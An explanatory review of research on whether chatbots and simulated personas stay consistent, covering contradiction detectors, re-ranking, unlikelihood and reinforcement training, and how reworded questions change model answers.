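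In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had one AI agent play a customer and another a seller, for example to book a hotel room. Sometimes the customer began to talk like the seller. Depending on the product, this happened in 2–10% of conversations with GPT-5 and 64–73% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The problem typically began after seven or eight turns, and telling the customer that the hotel's revenue was none of its concern did not eliminate it. Requiring the agent to state its role in every reply helped most, lowering the rate to about 9%. Like repeated attention, this brings the role back just before the model writes. The 9% excludes the Gemini models, which had some of the highest rates and which the researchers could not test this way.

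Written personas also seem to hold up reasonably well under questioning. In *PICon*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) asked each of 80 simulated people 50 questions, many of them follow-ups to earlier answers, then repeated the first ten. They scored the answers for contradictions, factual errors and changes on repetition. None of the eight groups of simulated people did as well overall as 63 real participants. The three best groups all received their personas through the prompt or from a store of text, while the two worst used models given further training for the purpose. This favours written personas, but the prompted groups all ran on the same recent model, Gemini 3 Flash, and the others ran on different models, which may explain part of the gap.

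A newer problem is that models use their profiles too much. Shin, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation*, gave Persona-Chat profiles to four language models, including GPT-4.1. For messages on subjects the profile did not cover, where a natural reply would not mention it, adding the full profile raised a score for inappropriate use from 0.60 to 0.90. It also raised a widely used consistency score from 0.11 to 0.92, so by that measure a model would seem to improve if it answered a question about music by mentioning its two cats.

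Qian and colleagues used a separate component to decide whether a message concerned the profile, but a language model with a profile in its prompt has to decide this itself. Shin and colleagues influenced that decision by changing the model's internal activity. They measured how this activity differs when the model receives the whole profile instead of only the relevant sentences, and subtracted the average difference while the model was replying. For Llama 3.1, this lowered the score for inappropriate use from 0.92 to 0.74, while asking the model to reason step by step lowered it only to 0.87.

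## Can a chatbot be trained or filtered so that it does not contradict itself?

Training and filtering can both make contradictions rarer, but by less than most published scores suggest. A written profile gives a chatbot facts about its character, but ordinary training doesn't include checking replies against them. Several later remedies add that check, some when the chatbot chooses among candidate replies and others during training, by penalizing contradictory sentences or rewarding consistent ones.

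Each remedy needs a way to recognise a contradiction. Most use natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. For example, "I have a dog" entails "I have a pet", contradicts "I have no pets" and is neutral towards "I like tea".

### Labelling contradictions by their facts

Programs for this task already existed, but many had learned from descriptions of images. One of them correctly labelled only 46% of sentence pairs from conversations, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 35%. In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck and three colleagues therefore built a new training set from the Persona-Chat conversations.

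Crowdworkers reduced each of 10,832 profile sentences to a triple of subject, relation and object. "I have a pet dog" became (i, have_pet, dog). For each profile sentence, a program then searched the lines spoken by people with that sentence in their profile and gave its triple to any line that contained the object or closely resembled the sentence. "No, but my dog sometimes does" therefore also became (i, have_pet, dog).

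The label for each pair of sentences depended on their triples. Pairs with the same triple counted as entailment. Pairs counted as contradictions if their triples had conflicting relations (liking and disliking cooking), objects (short and tall), or numbers (three sisters and four). Neutral pairs included greetings matched with a profile sentence, and unrelated facts such as owning a car and having pets. The training set had 310,110 pairs, about a third of them contradictions.

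The method is inexpensive, but its rules produce some wrong labels. Applied literally, they would label any two different places of residence as a contradiction, including "I live in London" and "I live in England". Three crowdworkers labelled each of the 16,500 test pairs, and at least two of them agreed with the automatic label for only 75% of the pairs.

The best detector matched 88.2% of the automatic labels, and 92.5% of those that the crowdworkers supported. This implies that it also matched about three quarters of the labels they did not support, so it probably learned some of the rules' mistakes. It also made errors of its own, such as rating living in Hawaii as neutral towards living in New York, and eating only vegan food as neutral towards eating ham.

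### Moving contradictory replies down the list

Welleck and colleagues used the detector to re-rank the candidates of a chatbot that chooses its replies from existing ones. The detector compares each candidate with every sentence in the profile. If it finds a contradiction, the candidate's score $s_i$ becomes

$$s_i - \lambda\,(s_1 - s_k)\,c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the detector's confidence in the clearest contradiction it found, and $s_1$ and $s_k$ are the scores of the candidates ranked first and $k$-th. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Welleck and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ and $k = 10$.

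Suppose the profile includes "I have two cats" and the top candidate is "I do not have pets", with a score of 5.0. The tenth candidate scores 3.0, and the detector flags a contradiction in the top candidate with 90% confidence. The top candidate's new score is $5.0 - 1 \times (5.0 - 3.0) \times 0.9 = 3.2$, so any candidate that scores more than 3.2 without a contradiction now ranks above it.

The score gap between the first and tenth candidates limits the penalty. If the detector were certain that all of the top ten contradicted the profile, each would lose 2.0 points. The first would still have 3.0, enough to beat an eleventh candidate that scored 2.9 and did not contradict the profile.

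To test the method, Welleck and colleagues gave the chatbot 31 candidate replies at a time: the real reply, ten that entailed a profile sentence, ten that contradicted one and ten chosen at random. The table shows how often the chatbot ranked a contradictory reply first.

| Subject of the reply | Before re-ranking | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Possessions and family | 32.5% | 8.96% |
| Likes and dislikes | 17.6% | 4.1% |
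| Personal attributes | 8.0% | 5.7% |

Re-ranking also made the chatbot pick the real reply slightly more often in all three groups. But this was an easy test for the detector, because the contradictions came from the same kind of triples as its training data.

In live conversations, the improvement was smaller. Crowdworkers held 100 chats with each version of the chatbot and marked every reply that contradicted the profile or an earlier line. The share of contradictory replies fell from 23% to 19%. After adjusting for how strict each crowdworker was, it fell from 25% to 16%, with standard deviations of 8 and 6 points. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because the 9-point difference is about as large as its uncertainty. The improvement may have been smaller partly because the filter compared replies only with the profile, while the crowdworkers also marked contradictions of earlier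 lines.

### Comparing pairs of lines or reading the whole conversation

A chatbot can also contradict something that no profile mentions, such as its earlier opinion of a meal. To cover such cases, Nie and colleagues asked crowdworkers to continue existing conversations so that the last line contradicted an earlier one by the same speaker. Their collection, described in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, contains 17,713 conversations with a contradiction and as many without one. The crowdworkers also marked which earlier lines the last one contradicted.

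Nie and colleagues used this collection to train two detectors based on the same pretrained language model, RoBERTa. One received the whole conversation as a single text. The other compared the last line $u_n$ with each earlier line $u_i$ by the same speaker, one pair at a time, and took the highest probability of a contradiction:

$$\max_{i} f(u_i, u_n)$$

The table shows how often each detector was right.

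| Test conversations | Whole conversation | Pairs of lines |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions written by crowdworkers | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| Chats between people and chatbots | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| Crowdworkers' conversations with the contradicted lines removed | 34.4% | 78.4% |

The detector that read whole conversations did better on the kind of data it was trained on, and much worse on other data. The last row suggests why. With the contradicted lines removed, the final line had nothing left to contradict, but this detector still reported a contradiction about two times in three. It must have been responding to something else, perhaps to the way people write when asked to contradict themselves. Nie and colleagues also attribute its high score on the crowdworkers' contradictions to superficial patterns. Comparing pairs makes such shortcuts less useful, because the detector has to relate the last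 line to one particular earlier line. It doesn't eliminate them, since the pairwise detector also gave a false alarm in about a fifth of these cases.

Even an accuracy of 84.7% is less useful than it sounds, because contradictions were much more common in that test than in the complete chat logs. Half of the test chats ended in a contradiction, compared with only 381 of the 8,933 lines in the logs. Some of the crowdworkers were told to goad the chatbots into contradictions, so the natural rate may be lower still. On the complete logs, the pairwise detector found 74% of the contradictions, or about 283, but it also flagged around 900 harmless lines, so fewer than one in four of the lines it flagged were contradictions.

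A filter can tolerate false alarms if it has other good candidates to choose from. Nie and colleagues tested such a filter on BlenderBot, the chatbot from the role-playing experiments. They generated candidate replies either by beam search or by top-k sampling, which draws each word from the 40 most likely ones, and used the detector to re-rank them. The table gives the share of replies that the detector flagged as contradictory and the share that people judged contradictory. The rates are high because the chatbot had already contradicted itself in half of the test conversations.

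| Method | According to the detector | According to people |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| Beam search, re-ranked | 22.7% | 32.0% |
| Top-k sampling | 29.0% | 31.8% |
| Top-k sampling, re-ranked | 1.1% | 25.6% |

Re-ranking almost eliminated contradictions from the sampled replies by the detector's count, but it removed about a fifth of them by the human count. Nie and colleagues warn that the detector's figure of 1.1% is too optimistic because the program searched for replies that the detector would accept, which included contradictions that the detector missed. The detector is a better guide when it has not been used to select the replies. Across different chatbots, its average score had a correlation of 0.81 with the rate of contradiction that people found.

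As in the role-playing experiments, beam search limited what the filter could do because its candidates were too similar. Switching from beam search to sampling, without a filter, reduced the number of contradictions people found about as much as filtering did. The test may exaggerate the effect of any such change, though, because it uses conversations selected because a chatbot had failed in them, and a different method is likely to do better there.

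### Making contradictory sentences less likely

A filter leaves the chatbot itself unchanged and has to run for every reply. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, changed the chatbot's own probabilities instead. (This is Margaret Li, whereas Jiwei Li led the work on the Speaker Model.)

Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for unwanted sentences to the usual training. If $x$ is the conversation so far, $y^+$ an acceptable reply and $y^-$ a contradictory one, training tries to minimise

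$$-\sum_t \log p(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_t \log\bigl(1 - p(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\bigr)$$

The first sum is the usual training loss. The second is large when the model gives the words of the contradictory reply a high probability. If the model gives one of these words a probability of 0.9, the penalty is $-\log 0.1 = 2.3$, while at 0.01 it is 0.01. The setting $\alpha$ controls the weight of this penalty.

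The acceptable and contradictory sentences came from Dialogue NLI. Training penalizes every word of a contradictory sentence, including harmless ones such as "I" and "have", so it relies on the acceptable sentences to keep those words probable elsewhere.

Before this training, the model had a good perplexity of 11.4 on Persona-Chat conversations, but it often assigned a higher probability to contradictions than to harmless remarks. The table gives its perplexity on three types of sentence (lower means more likely). The model received a single earlier sentence in one test and a full conversation with a profile in the other.

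| Type of sentence | One sentence, before | One sentence, after | Full conversation, before | Full conversation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the same fact | 17.5 | 26.6 | 23.3 | 21.5 |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 | 45.1 | 40.3 |
| Contradictory | 12.5 | 248.9 | 35.9 | 63.5 |

Li and colleagues believe the model had assigned contradictions a high probability because they share so many words with the sentence they contradict. In one example, a speaker mentioned working in real estate for 12 years. Before training, a near copy that said "fifteen years" had a perplexity of 3.1 and a correct paraphrase had 3.9, where lower means more likely. After training, the near copy's perplexity rose to 17.6, while the paraphrase's was 3.8.

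The trained model's predictions also changed with a single "not". When the speaker had earlier said that they did not like running, "I love running" had a perplexity of 226.9 and "I despise running" 9.4. Without the "not", the figures were 3.1 and 247.1. The training reduced general quality only slightly, as perplexity on ordinary Persona-Chat conversations rose from 11.4 to 11.9.

The gain was much smaller in full conversations, which are closer to real use. Before training, the model ranked a neutral sentence above a contradictory one 37% of the time. Training raised this to 70%, so it still ranked the contradictory sentence higher in nearly a third of cases.

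The experiment also used sentences that the researchers supplied and, as Nie and colleagues point out, did not measure how often the model contradicted itself in its own replies. This matters because unlikelihood training did not reduce mistaken identity when Shuster and colleagues tested it in live chats, although they penalised a different set of words.

### Rewarding consistent replies

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a reply, a separate program scores it, and training raises the probability of replies with high scores. The score can come from any program, including an NLI detector that needs a finished sentence.

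Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, were early to use NLI in this way. Their reward combined two scores:

$$R = 0.4\,R_{\text{natural}} + 0.6\,(E - C)$$

$R_{\text{natural}}$ is the probability, according to a classifier, that a human wrote the reply. $E$ is the detector's highest confidence that the reply entails a profile sentence, and $C$ is its highest confidence that the reply contradicts one.

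Suppose three replies all have a naturalness of 0.9. A reply that entails a profile sentence with confidence 0.8 gets a reward of $0.36 + 0.48 = 0.84$. A neutral reply gets 0.36, and one that contradicts the profile with confidence 0.8 gets $0.36 - 0.48 = -0.12$. This reward therefore discourages contradictions, but it also encourages the model to mention its profile.

On Persona-Chat, the share of replies that contradicted the profile fell from 12.1% to 5.6%, and the share that entailed part of it rose from 13.2% to 19.1%. The naturalness score was essential. When Song and colleagues rewarded only consistency, contradictions fell to 7.2%, but perplexity rose from 34.5 to 41.3 and the replies became much more repetitive.

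The NLI model that counted these contradictions was different from the one that gave the rewards, which is a sensible precaution. But both were trained on Dialogue NLI, so they may share its mistakes. The counting model also mislabelled about 11% of test pairs, so it is hard to take a rate of 5.6% literally. And it counted a reply as entailment if the reply entailed any profile sentence, even if the reply contradicted another.

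Song and colleagues also had people count the contradictions, but found no statistically significant differences because the judges considered most replies neutral. The judges rated the quality of the new model's replies somewhat higher, at an average of 1.20 out of 2, compared with 1.12 for the best alternative.

### A language model as the judge

Large language models made it possible to replace the specialised detector with a general one. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) wanted models that could play people convincingly, so that developers could use them to train and test other systems. The models played a partner for casual conversation, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient talking to a therapist. Models often play such roles badly. For example, a simulated patient with depression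 may become cheerful after a few encouraging remarks.

The judge was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. It answered yes-or-no questions about consistency, and Abdulhai and colleagues used the answers to calculate three scores between 0 and 1.

*Prompt-to-line consistency* is the share of the speaker's lines that fit the persona in the prompt. If $J(P, r_t)$ is 1 when line $r_t$ fits the persona $P$ and 0 when it doesn't, then over $T$ lines the score is

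$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

*Line-to-line consistency* is the share of lines, after the first, that conflict with none of the speaker's earlier lines:

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\,\min_{i<t}\, J(r_i, r_t)$$

Taking the minimum means that a single conflict makes a line count as inconsistent. In practice, the judge received the conversation so far and listed the lines that conflicted with the new one, which takes far fewer steps than checking every pair.

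To measure *Q&A consistency*, the judge wrote five multiple-choice questions about the persona, which the simulated person answered at different points in the conversation. The score is the share of answers that matched the persona.

These scores can differ sharply. In casual conversation, the smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.99 for line-to-line consistency but only 0.62 for prompt-to-line consistency. One of its characters, Ethan, was supposed to come from Wisconsin and work for a brewery, but he said he came from the Pacific Northwest and worked in search and rescue, then elaborated on this career for several lines. In longer conversations, line-to-line scores sometimes rose while prompt-to-line scores fell. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest this happened because a speaker who keeps to a false story contradicts the persona but not his own earlier lines.

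Ethan's case also shows a weakness in the prompt-to-line score. The judge evaluates each line without the rest of the conversation. It correctly rejected the claim about search and rescue, but it accepted a later line about Ethan's five years with the same organisation, because an interest in conservation fitted his persona.

Thirty people rated samples of the conversations to check the judge. According to the published tables, the judge agreed with them about 80% of the time, and they agreed with one another about 73%. (The text gives 77% and 69%.) Agreement varied by task and score, and was only 50% for Q&A consistency in casual conversation, the same as chance on a yes-or-no question.

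### Training on the judge's scores

Abdulhai and colleagues used the prompt-to-line score to train the smaller Llama model. They first used supervised fine-tuning to train it to reproduce existing conversations, which contained about 39,000 lines generated by three small language models. They then used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model wrote whole conversations, the judge scored each line, and PPO raised the probability of lines that did better than expected, while limiting how far each update could change the model. For comparison, they tried KTO, a method that learns from a fixed set of lines marked as good or bad.

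The table gives the prompt-to-line scores after training, from 40 new conversations for each task.

| Task | No extra training | Supervised fine-tuning | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual conversation | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

With PPO, the scores showed relative gains of 58.5% in casual conversation, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient. The improvement is larger when measured by the share of inconsistent lines, which fell from 38% to 2% in casual conversation, from 18% to 1% for the student and from 34% to 10% for the patient.

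Reinforcement learning does not explain all of this improvement, since supervised fine-tuning alone did just as well in casual conversation. PPO, the reinforcement learning method, was clearly better for the student and the patient, whose partners put pressure on them to change. A teacher may use a method that the student dislikes, and a therapist tries to make the patient feel better.

The patient was also the hardest role for larger models. Without extra training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.97 in casual conversation but 0.64 as the patient, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.99 and 0.46. Abdulhai and colleagues note that the usual post-training of assistants encourages a cheerful manner, which conflicts with playing a depressed patient. If this conflict explains the low scores, a bigger model won't necessarily solve the problem.

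The same judge supplied both the rewards and the final scores, which is the main reason for caution. BlenderBot's re-ranked replies showed how misleading such scores can be, although a large language model is probably less prone to this problem than the older detector. Abdulhai and colleagues write that human ratings of the trained models support the claim of improvement.

Consistency also declined as conversations grew longer in the hardest role, the patient. The trained model's score fell from 0.95 in 10-line conversations to 0.88 in 60-line ones, though the untrained model's fell further, from 0.74 to 0.57.

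Training only slightly lowered the model's score on a standard test of general instruction-following, from 22.9% to 22.5%. But consistency did not necessarily make the patient good at conversation. Another language model rated the trained patient 50% for coherence and 40% for adapting to the conversation, compared with 96% and 72% for the casual conversation partner.

Some change is also realistic, since people change their minds and a patient may improve during therapy. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise such changes, because it compares every line with a fixed description.

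### Where the Persona-Chat methods stand

Later work on Persona-Chat suggests that better language models have helped more than explicit training on contradictions. In *MoCoRP*, Lee, Choi and Lee (2025) trained a model to predict, before it writes a reply, whether the reply will entail each profile sentence, contradict it or do neither. The prediction then influences the reply from its first word.

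They compared this with BART, the same pretrained model without the extra step, on a later version of Persona-Chat. Perplexity was 10.32 with the step and 10.34 without it, and the models picked the real reply from a list 90.7% and 90.5% of the time, respectively. The step raised the consistency score from 15.0 to 16.0. This score adds a point for each profile sentence that the reply entails and subtracts one for each that it contradicts. The 2019 model TransferTransfo had a perplexity of 17.5 and a consistency score of 12.6, so most of the progress since then came with plain BART.

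Lee and colleagues also tried a version for larger models. One model writes a draft, an NLI detector labels how the draft relates to each profile sentence, and another copy of the model uses those labels to write the final reply. In the fully trained versions, the consistency score rose slightly with Mistral (18.57 to 18.62) and Llama 3 (17.35 to 17.78), and fell with Qwen2 (21.20 to 20.70).

The data may leave little room for improvement. Lee and colleagues found that 84% of pairings between a profile sentence and a real reply were neutral and that contradictions were very rare, so a model has few chances to learn how to avoid a contradiction from most of these conversations.

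### Contradictions that these checks miss

A filter that only looks for contradictions will rank "I don't know" above a specific claim, because bland replies contradict almost nothing. The re-ranking in the Speaker Model does the opposite. Abdulhai and colleagues' judge had the same weakness as the filter. It counted a simulated woman's line as consistent when she thanked her partner for sharing a passion for nature. Soon afterwards she copied her partner's description of Duluth word for word, although she was supposed to live in West Virginia. Abdulhai and colleagues also suspect a trade-off between rich and stable conversation, because the small Llama model wrote more varied lines than Mistral but scored lower for consistency with the persona in two of the three tasks.

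Rewarding entailment, as Song and colleagues did, discourages bland replies, but it may encourage the overuse of profiles that Shin and colleagues found. A better reward would favor a specific answer when the question calls for one and discourage bringing up the profile otherwise. That requires judging whether a reply answers the question, which NLI labels don't indicate.

Detectors that compare two sentences also leave out the surrounding conversation. If a chatbot answers "16" when asked how old it is and "18" when asked its age, a detector that compares only the chatbot's lines receives only two numbers. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their pairwise method can't handle reasoning that depends on what the other speaker said. Including the question with each answer would help in this case.

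Other contradictions take more than two statements. A speaker might say that she is an only child, that she has never married, and that her nephew is staying with her. Any two of these can be true, since an only child may have a nephew by marriage, but all three can't be, at least if "nephew" has its usual meaning. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* explicitly leaves out relationships like this. A language model that reads the whole conversation could catch them in principle, although the older detector that read whole conversations was less reliable in chats with real chatbots.

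Finally, a check can only compare a reply with an earlier statement, so it misses contradictions between separate chats unless the profile covers the subject. A developer could store everything the chatbot has claimed about itself and check new replies against that record, but these experiments compared replies only with a profile or the current conversation. None of them measured how often a chatbot's answers matched when the same question was worded two ways.

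## Do present-day models still answer reworded questions differently?

Present-day models still answer some reworded questions differently, although stronger models do so less often. Most tests of this use questions about facts or mathematics. These have a true answer, unlike questions about a chatbot's invented home town, so contradictions in the two cases are likely to have different causes.

Training on text by many different people can explain why a chatbot contradicts itself about where it lives, but it explains little of the disagreement about facts such as the capital of France, because almost everyone who names it writes "Paris". Contradictions about facts more likely occur when the model has learned the fact weakly. If a fact appears only a few times in the training data, the right answer may be only slightly more probable than a wrong one, and rewording the question can change which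 one is more probable.

The mixture of speakers may still play a part in popular misconceptions, because people do disagree about those.

### One question in many wordings

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on about 2,800 questions from four benchmarks (standard sets of questions with known answers). SimpleQA has short factual questions, many of them obscure, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. GSM8K has school arithmetic problems, and MATH-500 has harder mathematics problems.

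The language model GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased each question following a hint, such as to reorder the clauses or use a casual tone. A program discarded any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the two versions meant the same thing, and a natural language inference (NLI) model checked that each entailed the other. People who judged about 1,250 of the pairs agreed with these checks 92–98% of the time, depending on the benchmark. All the models answered without random sampling.

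Suppose a model correctly answers four out of five wordings of the same question. Its average accuracy on that question is 0.8, its "any" score is 1 because at least one answer was right, and its "strict" score is 0 because not all of them were. An ordinary benchmark uses only one wording, so it would record a success or a failure depending on which of the five it used.

The "any" score is meant to show which questions a model can answer in at least one wording, and the "strict" score which it can answer reliably. Both depend on the number of wordings tested. If a model has a 0.8 chance of being right on each new wording, it has a 33% chance of getting all five right but only an 11% chance of getting ten right, so strict scores are not comparable between studies that use different numbers of wordings.

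Faghih and colleagues also labelled answers to factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and answers to mathematical questions as correct or incorrect. They then counted how often the label for the original wording differed from the most common label across all wordings.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by 0 to 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. Individual answers were much less stable. The label changed for up to 23% of questions, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets received conflicting labels.

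Average accuracy hides these differences because gains and losses cancel out. GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions right in their original wording and 38.4% right by majority vote across the wordings. But about 4.3% of all the questions went from right to not right, and about 4.4% went the other way.

The table shows the scores of four of the models on TruthfulQA.

| Model | Original wording | Average over wordings | Right at least once | Right every time |
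|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 65.2% | 61.3% | 75.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 72.2% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 28.8% | 29.6% | 51.0% | 13.1% |

GPT-4.1 appears able to answer about three quarters of the questions, but it got every wording right for fewer than three fifths of them.

Small models had the highest rates of conflict, and many of their conflicts were between giving a wrong answer and giving none. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters got only about 1% of the SimpleQA questions right, yet its labels conflicted in 47% of the sets, so nearly all of its conflicts must have been of this kind.

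For GPT-4.1, 14% of questions changed label on SimpleQA, 9% on TruthfulQA, 5% on MATH-500 and 3% on GSM8K. The rate is highest for obscure facts and lowest for school arithmetic, which fits the idea of weakly held knowledge. However, the factual questions also had a third label, which gave them one more way to change. Faghih and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism, though they did not test it, in which different wordings activate different patterns inside the network and only some of those patterns lead to the stored fact.

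GPT-4.1 was also the strongest model in the study. OpenAI released it in April 2025, so these figures do not describe the leading models of late 2026.

### How much of this is due to wording?

Some of the paraphrases probably changed the question. On GSM8K, people agreed with the automatic checks 92.4% of the time, and each problem had about eight paraphrases. If the errors were independent, about half the problems would have at least one paraphrase that people would reject. This could explain why average accuracy on GSM8K fell for all 13 models, by 3 to 6 points, while the majority vote usually changed less.

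Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis using only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, which raised agreement with people to about 97.7%. The share of questions on which a model changed its label fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed at about 18% for the smallest Qwen3 model. Faulty paraphrases therefore seem to explain a good part of the inconsistency of strong models on easy problems, but not the inconsistency of weak models.

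The strict scores for mathematics are also uncertain. One appendix table gives GPT-4.1 a strict score of 70.0% on GSM8K, and another gives it 87.2%. The lower figure fits the rest of the appendix, which implies that 26.5% of the sets had conflicting answers, not the 15% reported in the main results. If the appendix is right, the maximum of 47% is too low.

In October, a follow-up by Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, separated the effect of wording from random variation between answers. Four models answered up to 150 questions from each of three benchmarks, with seven wordings per question and five random samples per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to a question were more likely to differ in correctness when the wording changed than when it stayed the same. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on TruthfulQA,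 the rates were 17.2% with different wordings and 6.6% with the same wording.

In the follow-up, Faghih and colleagues also found that turning off sampling does not make a model perfectly repeatable. When they ran the GSM8K test twice with identical settings, 1.2–2.3% of the outcomes for paraphrases changed, because of small variations in how the computers ran the models. For GPT-4.1-mini, the outcome changed on 1.0% of the original questions. Rewording had changed the label on 1.4% of questions under the stricter check, which is only slightly more, so wording may have had very little effect on this model's arithmetic.

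### Asking the model to reword the question

If a model has stored an answer that only some wordings retrieve, the model might answer more accurately after rewording the question. Faghih and colleagues tested this on part of SimpleQA by telling seven models to write several paraphrases of each question before giving a single answer.

| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
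|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% | 18.4% | 25.5% | 18.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% | 12.3% | 39.5% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 4.0% | 5.8% | 39.2% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 2.7% | 4.0% | 48.3% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.4% | 21.8% |

Six of the seven models got more questions right, which Faghih and colleagues take as evidence that the method recovers hidden knowledge. But the main effect on most of them was more guessing. GPT-3.5's right answers rose by 3 points and its wrong answers by 29, so the answers it gave became less reliable. GPT-4o became more cautious and gave fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones.

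Only GPT-4.1 gained right answers with almost no increase in wrong ones, but it gained just 2.4 points. Its "any" score on SimpleQA, which counts a question as correct if the model answers it correctly in at least one wording, was about 11 points above its ordinary accuracy. The method therefore recovered perhaps a fifth of that difference.

### Newer models

The evidence on newer models is thinner, but it suggests that they are more consistent. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, released in August 2025. The paper trained small models to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but lead another model to answer it wrongly. When GPT-5 had answered the original question correctly, a single paraphrase led it to a wrong answer 4.5–9.9% of the time, depending on the benchmark and the paraphraser. At least one of five paraphrases did so for 12–26% of those questions.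 For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the ranges were 30–48% and 71–87%.

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, since the paraphrasers were rewarded for causing errors. Starting from questions that GPT-5 had got right also raises the rates, because some of those answers were lucky and might have been wrong on a second try even with the same wording.

The errors also seem to cluster on certain questions. If each paraphrase had an independent 9.9% chance of causing an error, about 41% of the questions would have an error on at least one of their five paraphrases, but only 26% did. We would expect this if the model knows most of these facts well and a few weakly.

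Moral judgements are a useful comparison because rewording a dilemma shouldn't change the verdict, even when people disagree about the right answer. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave ten dilemmas, each in two wordings, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each model gave the same yes-or-no verdict on both wordings of at least nine of the ten dilemmas, with and without extended reasoning.

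This is encouraging, but ten pairs is a very small sample. Madur puts the uncertainty at about 20 percentage points either way. A model that changed its verdict on one pair in five would still give matching verdicts on 9 or 10 pairs in 38% of such tests. All five models received the same ten pairs, so their combined results are not equivalent to a test of fifty different pairs.

A larger test of dilemmas, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), used 262 reworded questions about what to deal with first. Rewording did not reliably change how often any of four models made a particular choice. But individual choices can change in both directions and leave the overall rate the same, as happened with accuracy on SimpleQA. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), rewording questions about microscope images of tissue also had no detectable effect on four systems' accuracy, but it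 changed 8–23% of their answers.

Changes in individual answers sometimes add up to a shift in the overall score. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), answers to two versions of a political questionnaire agreed closely, with agreement scores of 0.92 to 0.94 across all the models. Yet in English, rewording moved four of the models by 0.9 to 2.5 points in the same direction on the economic scale, which runs from −10 to 10.

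A high similarity score can also hide a change that matters. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) asked these two models 15 questions about bird flu. They asked each question 30 times in its original form and 30 times in each of five versions that called for a particular style of reasoning. They then turned the answers into vectors and compared the vectors' directions. The average scores were between 0.93 and 0.97, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0.5 means unrelated.

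The models evidently made much the same points each time. But two answers about whether thoroughly cooked meat from infected poultry is safe could share most of their points and still reach opposite conclusions. GPT-5 even scored higher across different versions of a question than across repeats of the same version, probably because Dalla Pria and colleagues averaged the 30 answers to each version before comparing versions, which removes most of the random variation.

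### Does consistency simply follow from competence?

If weak knowledge causes these contradictions, models should become consistent as they master a subject, without any special training. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that they do. They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets under 24 conditions, including paraphrases, different temperatures, and stray characters in the prompt. They counted a model as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer under all 24.

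Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency across models and datasets. On the easy task of deciding whether film reviews were favourable, the models were 95–97% accurate and gave the same answer under every condition for 81–94% of the reviews. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) similarly reports that larger models within a series are less sensitive to the wording of prompts.

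Part of this relationship is automatic, since a model that is always right must also be consistent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues therefore compared their results with chance. If a model is right under each condition independently with probability $p$, it will be right under all 24 with probability $p^{24}$. For the film reviews, this gives 33–54%, well below the actual consistency.

That comparison is weaker than it seems because the formula treats every question as equally hard. A model that always classified the same 95% of reviews correctly and always got the other 5% wrong would be perfectly consistent, but the formula would predict only 29% consistency. Beating the formula therefore mainly shows that some questions are harder than others. The link between low accuracy and low consistency is more informative, because a model could have given the same wrong answer every time.

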